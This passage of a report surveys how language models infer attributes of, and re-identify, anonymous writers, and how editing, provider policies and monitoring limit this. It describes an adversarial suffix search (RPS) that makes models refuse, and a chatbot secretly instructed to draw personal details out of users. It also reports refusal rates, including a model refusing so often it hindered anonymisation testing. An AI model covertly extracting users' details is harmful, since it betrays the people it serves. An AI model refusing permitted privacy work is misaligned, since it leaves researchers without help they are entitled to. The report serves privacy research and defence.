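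In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic acknowledges that identifying information could get through several stages, especially if their failures are correlated. If the extracting model and the auditor each miss 10% of identifying descriptions, 1% would get past both if their failures are independent, but as much as 10% could if both overlook the same kinds of phrase. Anthropic says it regularly audits the safeguards and plans to adopt newer Claude models for them. A newer model may miss less, but using it at every stage would not make the failures independent.

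### What should count as identifiable?

A model needs a standard for deciding when a description is specific enough to flag. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats a person as identifiable if someone could identify them, directly or indirectly, by means "reasonably likely to be used". Under Recital 26, that likelihood depends on objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. The regulation sets no minimum number of people a description must fit to count as non-identifying.

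Some other standards set a numerical limit. Krčo and colleagues explain that the British standard for health data requires at least five people to share any recorded combination of attributes, which gives an outsider at most a 20% chance of picking the right person. A guideline from the UN's humanitarian coordination office sets the limit at 5%, which would require 20 people. A description that fits ten people would pass the British standard but fail the UN one, so a judge's error rate depends partly on which threshold its developers choose.

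Because the legal test refers to available technology, whether the same text counts as identifiable can change as agents make searches faster and cheaper. British guidance already tells organisations to consider language models when they assess what a "motivated intruder" could find out. A model that flags descriptions based on what models could do in 2023 would therefore miss some that are identifiable today.

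Courts must also decide whose ability to identify a person counts. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice considered comments that the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected from a bank's shareholders and creditors. The Board replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The Court held that such data is not automatically personal data for every recipient, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the Board's duty to inform the commenters about recipients of their data depended on whether the Board itself could identify the commenters when it collected the comments.

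In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if a later recipient has such means. The change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject it.

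Under the proposed definition, a chat provider that cannot identify the nurse could treat the message about the nurse as anonymous, even though any colleague who received it would know who it described. A model built to protect the nurse would have to consider what likely readers know, even where the legal test depends only on what the provider can find out.

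## Does editing or rewriting a text stop the inference?

Editing makes inference harder but rarely stops it. In one test on Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 87% of the labeled attributes correctly from the original comments. This fell to 66% after a commercial tool had masked names, places and similar details, and to 42% after a language model had rewritten the comments five times. However, each round of rewriting also removes more of the writer's meaning.

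### Masking names and places

Most privacy software detects entities, such as places and dates, and masks them. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through Microsoft's Azure Language Service and replaced the entities it detected with asterisks. They masked places, addresses, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers, sums of money and people (including words such as "husband") whenever the tool's confidence score was above 40%. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%.

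The table covers the five attributes that the tool could be expected to hide: location, age, occupation, birthplace and income.

| Hardness for a human reader | Labels | Correct, original text | Correct, masked text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (almost stated) | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13.6 |
| 4 (needs a search) | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 31.6 |
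| 5 | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 7.7 |
| All | 507 | 80.9% | 54.0% | 26.8 |

Masking works best on the plainest disclosures because the answer is usually an entity. For example, "I live in Leeds" reveals no city once the tool masks "Leeds". In harder cases, the evidence is in ordinary words, which the tool doesn't mask. Level four is an exception because lookups often depend on a single name, which the tool does mask. The drop at level five is one label out of 13.

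A comment can also reveal a place without containing a place name for an entity detector to mask. In an example from the same research group, someone mentions walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after their final exams. The phrase refers to the half-time show at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

### Rewriting against a model that keeps guessing

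In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should test an edited text by asking a strong model to infer the writer's attributes from it. They give the example of someone who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and that they are now 25. A tool that masks only one of these statements catches half of the revealing words but does not protect the writer's age.

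Their method, *adversarial anonymisation*, applies the same test while editing:

1. The user chooses which attributes to hide.
2. One model tries to infer those attributes from the text and explains its evidence.
3. A second model receives the text and the inferences, and removes, blurs or generalises the passages that gave the attributes away.
4. The first model reads the new version without seeing the earlier ones, and the loop repeats until it can infer nothing or reaches a set number of rounds.

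Here is an invented comment whose writer wants to hide their city, job and age:

> Third winter on the trams here and I still dread a hill start on the 28 when the cobbles are wet. My daughter starts school in September, so at least the early shift makes sense now.

In the first round, the inferring model might answer Lisbon, where the number 28 tram climbs steep cobbled streets. It might add that the writer drives a tram, because of the hill starts and the early shift, and is between 25 and 40, because of the daughter's age. The second model then rewrites the comment:

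> I've been driving for a living for a few winters, and I still dread the steep streets when it's wet. My daughter starts school soon, so at least the early shift makes sense now.

In the second round, the inferring model can no longer name the city, but it still recognises a professional driver and makes the same guess about age. The next version removes both clues:

> A few years into this job and I still dread the bad-weather days. At least the hours suit my family now.

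Any guess about the writer's age now relies mostly on averages. But readers can no longer tell that the comment is about trams, so another tram driver would not know to reply with advice on hill starts.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 of the shorter PersonalReddit profiles, using GPT-4 to infer the attributes, rewrite the text and run the final evaluation.

| Version of the comments | Attributes GPT-4 inferred correctly |
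|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Masked by Azure | 66.3% |
| Rewritten, three rounds | 45.3% |
| Rewritten, five rounds | 41.6% |

GPT-4 protected the text better in two rounds of rewriting with the first model's inferences than in five rounds without them. A program that only paraphrased the comments changed the text a great deal but barely improved privacy.

Some of the remaining 41.6% comes from chance or the topic of the text, rather than from clues that the rewriting missed. Four of the attributes have fixed options, and random guesses on those four alone would match about 20% of the labels in the full dataset. In one kind of case, the rewriting model removed every mention of the writer's sex from a comment about lipstick, but GPT-4 still guessed "female" from the topic. GPT-4's ratings of its own correct answers also cited direct evidence less often after the rewriting.

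The method also works better on precise facts than on broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could infer the city in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after masking, though it could still infer the country in 46.1%. This is a better result than the average suggests, because knowing the city leaves far fewer people who could have written the text than knowing the country does.

Using GPT-4 in every role could make the method look more effective than it is, since the rewriting may target that model's particular habits. Staab and colleagues repeated the final test with other models and considered the main results representative. The method also protects only the attributes on its list, as Krčo and colleagues' tests of a similar program showed.

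### How much meaning is lost?

Fifty people rated 200 edited texts from a synthetic dataset, with five ratings per text. Azure had masked half of the texts, and GPT-4 had rewritten the other half. In the table, readability and meaning are scored from 0 to 1, and the last row gives the share of texts that most raters would have used instead of the original in an online conversation.

| | Azure | GPT-4, round 1 | GPT-4, round 2 | GPT-4, round 3 |
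|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Meaning kept | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Usable | 37% | 100% | 91% | 88% |

Masking is worse than rewriting on every measure, because asterisks are hard to read and hide details that may have been harmless. The rewritten texts stay readable but lose more of their meaning with each round. Raters may also have accepted the changes more readily than the original writers would, because the raters had not written the texts themselves.

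The loss matters more when a text describes somebody else. Changing "Is the nurse who was suspended after the March incident back yet?" to "Is our colleague back yet?" protects the nurse, but the recipient may not know who is meant. The identifying detail was there to make that clear, so removing it defeats the purpose of the message. These studies measured only what a text reveals about its writer.

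Cost is a smaller obstacle, since each round with GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment. Llama 3.1 70B came close to GPT-4's results, and because Meta released the model's weights, users can run it on their own hardware without sending the text to a company.

### A more targeted successor

Yan and colleagues tried to improve the loop with a method called TRACE. It also gives the rewriting model a list of the words that a small model weighted most heavily just before making its inference, and a step-by-step account of how a reader could infer the attribute from the text. They compared TRACE with the original loop, using GPT-4o to rewrite the text in both.

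| Text | Inferring model | Unedited | Original loop | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 525 synthetic examples | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 525 synthetic examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| SynthPAI | GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| SynthPAI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% |

TRACE is clearly better on SynthPAI but about level with the original loop on the other dataset. On that dataset, it helped more when the weaker GPT-3.5 rewrote the text, cutting GPT-3.5's own inference accuracy from 37.1% to 26.9%. But a usefulness score assigned by a language model also fell, from 91.7 to 80.8 out of 100. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, the reported usefulness scores were almost equal, at 88.3 for the original loop and 86.7 for TRACE. However, the table with these scores appears to pair them with inference results for text GPT-3.5 rewrote, which makes TRACE's trade-off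 look better than it does with the results for GPT-4o's rewrites.

First-guess accuracy also understates how much a model can still infer from an edited text. After TRACE, GPT-3.5's first guess was right 26.9% of the time, but one of its three guesses was right 56.4% of the time. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since two guesses cover both options for gender. For an attribute such as occupation, however, three guesses give an investigator a short list to check.

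In tests on a small Llama model, rewriting hid some attributes better than others. TRACE cut the model's accuracy on location from 73.6% to 6.9% and on birthplace from 83.8% to 15.0%, but on income only from 51.3% to 41.3%. Accuracy on gender fell from 79.3% to 52.8%, about the same as guessing at random between two options.

### Making the model refuse

Because a model can always guess among a few options, Yan and colleagues also tried to stop it from answering. Their second method, RPS, leaves the writer's words unchanged and adds a short string of text at the end, intended to make a model refuse requests to infer the writer's attributes.

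A program finds the string by trial and error. It starts with a hand-written phrase, replaces a few tokens at random and keeps the changes that make a refusal more likely. The score for a string *s* is:

*J*(*s*) = log *P*(first word is "I") + *β* × log *P*(second word is "apologize" or "cannot", given that the first is "I")

The weight *β* sets how much the second word counts. The search first raises the probability of "I" to about 80%, then the probability of a refusal word to about 55%, and stops after at most 10,000 attempts.

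On four small open-weight models, RPS alone cut accuracy on the synthetic examples from 50–57% to 0–6.5%. Those scores count every refusal as a failed inference. If the investigator guesses at random whenever the model refuses, accuracy is 13–18%.

The evidence that the defence works across models is limited to small models. A string built for three Llama models together also worked on two newer ones that the search had not used, cutting accuracy from 54% to 0% on one and from 33% to 7% on the other. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 tended to supply the attributes even after starting with a refusal. For that model, Yan and colleagues needed a different kind of string that pushes it towards a specific wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman, which reduced accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

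They report no results for either kind of string on GPT-4o or Gemini, because the search needs word probabilities that they could not get from those models. An earlier defence that also perturbs the text lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the synthetic examples only from 71.2% to 65.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 68.4% to 63.2%.

An added string also leaves every clue in the text. An investigator who notices the string can delete it and run the model again, and a human reader can ignore it. The main experiments varied the wording of the investigator's prompt but did not test an investigator who removes the string. This kind of defence might deter someone who profiles thousands of accounts automatically without inspecting the text, but it offers little protection against a person interested in one particular writer.

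### Can people protect themselves?

In a study by Wang and colleagues, 240 Americans each saw four of 32 short SynthPAI comments. After participants judged what a model could infer from a comment, the researchers told them the right attribute and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. The researchers also gave ChatGPT the same task with a simple prompt, and tested Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details and replaces them with placeholders or more general wording.

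| Who or what edited the comment | Edits that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% |
| Participants | 27.6% |
| Rescriber, placeholders | 24.0% |
| Rescriber, more general wording | 12.0% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to change, and its designers built it to remove explicit details, not to block inference.

The participants' 27.6% success rate is probably higher than people would manage alone, because the participants knew which attribute to hide. They had recognised it themselves only 48% of the time, and frequent chatbot users did no better than others. If noticing a risk and fixing it were independent, people would protect about 13% of revealing comments. However, the comments were about invented people, and participants might do better with their own secrets because they would take more care.

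Many participants changed the wording but kept the clue. In one comment, a taxi driver says that people respected "me driving them around" more after the driver turned 30. A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the job. When ChatGPT replaced the driving with "interacting with them", the model no longer inferred the job.

Wang and colleagues classified 124 of the participants' edits by strategy. An edit could use more than one.

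| Strategy | Edits using it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or replacing words | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting words | 33% | 63% |
| Making a detail more general | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

These success rates are too high to apply to edits in general, because the researchers picked equal numbers of successful and failed edits where they could, but most edits in the full study failed. The ranking is more informative, although the figure for ambiguity is based on only 14 edits. Paraphrasing worked when the new word removed the clue itself, as when one participant replaced "shakshuka", a dish that pointed to the writer's birthplace.

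Successful edits changed the original text more than failed ones did, but most still scored above 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. If a short comment contains only one clue, a writer who finds it can often remove it without changing the text much.

### Disguising a writer the model knows

Hiding an attribute differs from hiding a writer whose work a model has learned to recognise. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author.

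| Text | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Six contributors' unpublished reviews | Both | about 41% | about 15% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting made the unpublished reviews much harder to attribute, but six people wrote all of them, so the size of the effect may differ for other reviewers. Papers remained almost as easy to attribute as before. The rewriting had to preserve their content, and a paper's subject, methods and citations point to its authors.

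Rewriting protected the best-known writers least. Opus 5.5 rated the writer as very familiar for 34 stories. It named the writer for 32 of them from the original text, and still did so for an average of 27.5 after rewriting. Desai and colleagues report no rewriting results for Fable 5.2, the strongest model in their main tests, so its accuracy on rewritten text could be considerably higher than Opus 5.5's.

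Letting a model write most of the text may hide the author better. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of the public journal reviews that a detector classified as human, 24% of those classified as mixed and 3.5% of those classified as machine-written. However, these are different reviews by different people, and reviewers who rely on AI may already be less familiar to the model. A review written largely by a model may also contain less of the reviewer's own thinking.

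### Newer models and old posts

An edited text can reveal more to one model than to another. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the SynthPAI comments using the original loop, Yan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could still infer 40.0% of the attributes, while GPT-4o inferred 45.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred 47.6%. A writer who checked the rewritten comments only with GPT-3.5 would have underestimated the risk from the other two models. Anyone who keeps a copy of an edited text can also run later models on it.

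Models' ability to name authors can change quickly. Fable 5.2 named the writers of nearly twice as many of Desai and colleagues' Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. New information can also weaken an edit, for example when a newspaper publishes a story that explains a vague reference. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test does not guarantee anonymity against a more capable model or a reader with more background knowledge. Anyone who calls a text safe should therefore state which model tested it, which attributes it looked for and when.

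Deleting old posts does not solve the problem either. Training on a post adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, and deleting the post later does not undo that adjustment. Desai and colleagues point out that the model may still recognise the writer in a new text. Copies can also survive. Staab and colleagues took the PersonalReddit comments from a public archive years after people had posted them.

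Deleting a post can still make it harder to find through a live search, and can keep it out of future training data if nobody has archived it. Deletion helps most against an investigator who has no copy and starts looking after the post is gone. It is too late to help a prolific writer whom current models already recognise.

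## Can providers allow detection and still prevent re-identification?

Providers can only partly prevent re-identification while allowing detection. A provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI can train its models to refuse to name people, watch for accounts that investigate strangers, and restrict searches for home addresses. But to warn a writer about an identifying clue, a model must already do much of the analysis needed to identify the writer from it. Refusals are also uncommon. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but for fewer than 2% of documents.

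### One complaint, two readers

Suppose a care worker drafts an anonymous complaint about staffing. It mentions a night when two alarms failed and a training course the writer attended in May. Before sending it, the care worker asks a model whether the manager could tell who wrote it. The manager later receives a copy and asks a model which employee wrote it.

| | Care worker | Manager |
|---|---|---|
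| Request | Could my manager tell who wrote this? | Who on my staff wrote this? |
| Clues the model needs | The night shift and the course | The night shift and the course |
| Useful output | A list of clues to remove | A name, or a list of clues |
| Use | Editing the complaint | Finding the writer |

A provider can see the request and control the output, but it usually learns nothing about how the output is used. Even if the model withholds names, a manager with the staff rota and the course register could identify the writer from a list of clues. Withholding names therefore works much better against a stranger, who has neither record, than against an employer or a colleague.

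### How often models refuse

When Staab and colleagues tested models on Reddit profiles in 2023, Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests to infer personal attributes, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, so a filter for those topics may have caused them. Such a filter would do little for privacy, because it would still allow someone to profile a stranger who writes about trams. It would also block an abuse survivor who wants to know what a post reveals.

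Later figures range from about 1% to 67%, largely because the studies counted different things.

| Test | Task | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Infer attributes from Reddit comments | Refusals | 0% to 10.7%, by provider |
| Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2, direct connection | Name the writer of a Reddit comment | Refusals and blocked requests | 14 of 1,258 (1.1%) |
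| Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2, Claude Code | Name the writer of a Reddit comment | Missing answers | 323 of 1,258 (25.7%) |
| Lermen and colleagues | Find a scientist by searching the web | Refusals and abstentions | 22 of 33 (67%) |

Lermen and colleagues did not separate refusals from cases in which the agent found no convincing match, so the agent's refusal rate could be anywhere from 0% to 67%. The distinction matters because a model that names no one for lack of evidence may well name another person if it finds more evidence about them.

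In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 sometimes refused to name the author and sometimes answered that the author was "anonymous", usually because it had too little evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. The prompt's instruction to name someone even when unsure probably reduced the number of non-answers.

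The product people use to access a model can matter as much as the model. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Fable 5.2 failed to answer 23 times as often as it did through a direct connection. Desai and colleagues conclude that developers could already make models refuse more often. That is probably right, but the extra refusals may not have protected many people. Through the direct connection, Fable 5.2 failed to name the right user for 69% of the comments, or about 870, and the 323 comments it left unanswered through Claude Code could all be among them.

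Refusals can also hinder privacy work. Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused to guess so often that it was unsuitable for their tests of anonymisation software.

### What the providers prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits identifying, unmasking or locating people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It permits journalism, content moderation and authorised security research, as long as they do not serve one of the prohibited purposes. So whether someone may unmask a pseudonymous writer depends on their motive, which may not appear in the conversation.

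OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, rely less on motive. They forbid people to aggregate, monitor or profile others' private information without authorisation, or to classify individuals by their personal traits, including "inferring sensitive attributes". A ban on an act is easier to apply than one that depends on motive. Read literally, however, the ban on classifying individuals could cover a detector that infers diabetes from a message in order to warn the sender. OpenAI may not intend this, since such a detector assesses a text and not a person, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

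Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars content that tracks or monitors people without their consent, or that uses personal data without legally required consent. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) allows the company behind the Grok chatbot to suspend or terminate accounts. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents and lists this one under the name xAI, quotes a clause against "stalking, doxing, or phishing". Doxing means publishing someone's identity or private details without their consent.

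These rules matter only if a provider notices violations. Anthropic says it monitors use and may warn users or slow, limit or end their access. A help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says Google uses both automated systems and human review. OpenAI says it monitors with privacy safeguards and lets users appeal. None of these statements gives the rate at which monitoring catches re-identification.

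A provider can also have a rule against privacy violations without a matching filter. Futurism reports that Grok gave accurate personal information about a private individual and named several relatives. The company's terms prohibited "violating a person's privacy", but the model card, which describes the model's safeguards, did not specifically list stalking or requests for personal information among the harmful requests its filters should reject.

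### Ordinary steps and suspicious accounts

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block re-identification, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which people also do for ordinary purposes. Recruiters summarise careers, for example, and librarians match records that may belong to the same author. A provider that blocked these tasks would mostly stop ordinary work.

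Providers can learn more from activity across a whole account than from a single request. Someone who submits the posts of 5,000 strangers and compares them with professional profiles looks different from someone checking a draft. Lermen and colleagues note that providers already try to detect and block the use of their models in cyberattacks, and suggest similar monitoring for re-identification. Such monitoring would work best against mass profiling. A stalker with one target might make only a few requests, which could look like those of someone trying to find an old friend.

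Monitoring is most valuable where the person at risk cannot see what is happening. Staab and colleagues gave a chatbot hidden instructions to draw personal details out of simulated users. Over 224 conversations, its guesses about location, age and sex were right 59% of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts. The company hosting the model could have read the hidden instructions, which a real user could not have seen.

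However, monitoring requires providers to examine private conversations. The care worker's draft would pass through the same systems as the manager's request, and a human reviewer might read both. Providers also cannot monitor open-weight models that people run on their own hardware, such as Kimi K3, which found the right name for many of Wen and Li's synthetic interviews.

Limits on people search protect someone at a later stage, when an investigator already has a name and wants an address. *Dear Chatbots Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, argues that refusing to give out addresses is not enough, because a chatbot could still explain how to get them elsewhere, for example from data brokers (companies that sell personal information). EPIC would prefer regulators to set guidelines, with industry standards as a second choice.

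Websites can help by making posts harder to collect in bulk. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how often programs can request user data, detecting automated collection and restricting large exports. Unlike a provider's safeguards, these measures also hinder people who use open-weight models, but they don't affect copies that archives already hold.

### A detector that names nobody

A developer who wants a detector only to give warnings can restrict what it returns, what it can look up, where it runs and what it stores. Most of the available evidence on how much these restrictions reduce performance comes from tests of inference and re-identification, so it gives only a rough idea of how well a detector would work.

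A warning can leave out the name and still be nearly as useful to the writer. Someone who mentions a suspended nurse knows who the nurse is, and a warning such as "this job and this event may identify someone" is enough to prompt an edit. Leaving out the model's reasoning is a greater loss, because the tests of adversarial anonymisation showed that rewriting protects a text much better when a model's inferences guide it.

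Writing out the evidence may also make the detector more accurate. Desai and colleagues tested this on a different task, deciding whether a person or a model had come up with a text's ideas. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to list its evidence, its accuracy rose by more than ten points on texts that combined human ideas with machine-written prose. A detector could therefore write out its reasoning, return only a category and delete the rest. Even a flag with no reasoning attached can expose people if it reaches the wrong reader, because an employer could use a list of flagged messages to choose which ones to investigate.

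Without web access, a detector cannot find the newspaper article that links a description to a name, and re-identification depended on such articles in the small test on Swiss court rulings. The detector could compensate by assuming that the press has covered every unusual event. It would then flag the nurse's suspension without looking it up, but it would also raise more false alarms about events the press never covered.

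Running the detector on the writer's device keeps the text away from the provider, but small models miss more than large ones. On *QuasiLeak-Bench*, small models scored far below the best commercial models until researchers trained one for the task. That improvement may not carry over to real messages.

Local models are even less suitable for checking whether someone could recognise a well-known writer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the authorship tests by Desai and colleagues, named only about a tenth as many ICML reviewers as Fable 5.2. A writer who tested a draft only on DeepSeek might wrongly conclude that it was safe, but testing it on Fable 5.2 would mean sending it to a company's servers. Contracts can reduce the privacy risk. Desai and colleagues ran DeepSeek only on hosts that retained no data, and used the other models under terms that excluded their texts from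 training.

A detector that keeps no record of earlier posts might flag none of a writer's posts, even though together they identify the writer. In the film-forum test by Lermen and colleagues, people became much easier to match as they discussed more films. Storing the history only on the writer's device would mostly solve this problem. But a provider that keeps no records itself cannot study the detector's mistakes or look for accounts that misuse it.

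### When finding the person is the point

Some investigators have good reasons to re-identify people or link their accounts. Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether agents can identify anyone in a dataset before releasing it, because nobody can take it back afterwards. Such a test requires the same searches as an attack, so blocking all such searches would prevent the people responsible for a dataset from finding out that it is unsafe.

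Investigators of influence campaigns look for supposedly independent accounts that one operator controls. They can often expose a campaign by showing that the accounts are linked, without naming the operator. But the risk of false accusations is high because the number of possible links, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* accounts, grows much faster than the number of accounts.

Suppose one operator runs 20 accounts, which form 190 pairs, and a method links half of those pairs but also wrongly links one in 10,000 of the other pairs. Both rates are invented for illustration.

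| Accounts compared | Pairs | Correct links | False links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |

With 10,000 accounts, nearly all the links are false, and each false link casts suspicion on two accounts. A real operator's accounts link to many of the others, so investigators can discard isolated matches. The platform can also check login records, which outsiders cannot see. Similar writing is therefore a reasonable basis for starting an inquiry, but a poor basis for a public accusation. The same method would also link someone's professional profile to the separate account where they post about an abusive marriage.

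Providers could reserve this kind of work for approved users. OpenAI requires approval for law-enforcement and intelligence uses and can grant individual partners exceptions to some of its rules. Anthropic lets approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar programme for privacy research could admit people who test datasets while keeping stricter limits for everyone else. But it would probably favour large institutions over freelance journalists, and approved users could still misuse their access. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers, and governments are among the actors that Lermen and colleagues fear could unmask dissidents and journalists.

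### People exposed and people wrongly named

A single correct identification can seriously harm a whistleblower or abuse survivor, so a method that finds only 5% of people is still dangerous to those it finds. Desai and colleagues add that academic reviewers could face retaliation from researchers whose papers they rejected, and that models could impersonate the writers they recognise.

People who are wrongly named can't prevent the mistake, because they did not write the text or take part in the event. About one in ten of the names that Lermen and colleagues' agent gave for Hacker News users were wrong. An employer who wrongly attributed an anonymous complaint to an employee might deny them a promotion without saying why, and an employee who found out would struggle to prove that they had not written it.

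Both papers describe these harms as risks and report no victims. Profiling for fraud has stronger experimental support. Lermen and colleagues describe an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which agents used public information to compile comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets. The deceptive emails the agents wrote from these profiles attracted about as many clicks as emails by human experts. But the agents already knew who their targets were.

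Being identifiable from a description can cause harm, as it did to the researcher in OLAF's press release and to the Swiss convicts who asked to change their names. But the press release came out more than two years before ChatGPT, and the Swiss cases involved human investigators. The Grok results in Futurism involved a model and a private individual, but they appear to come from a search for a known person. None of these is a confirmed case of someone being harmed after a model identified them from a text without names. Such cases would be hard to confirm, because the victim would first have to learn that someone had used a model.
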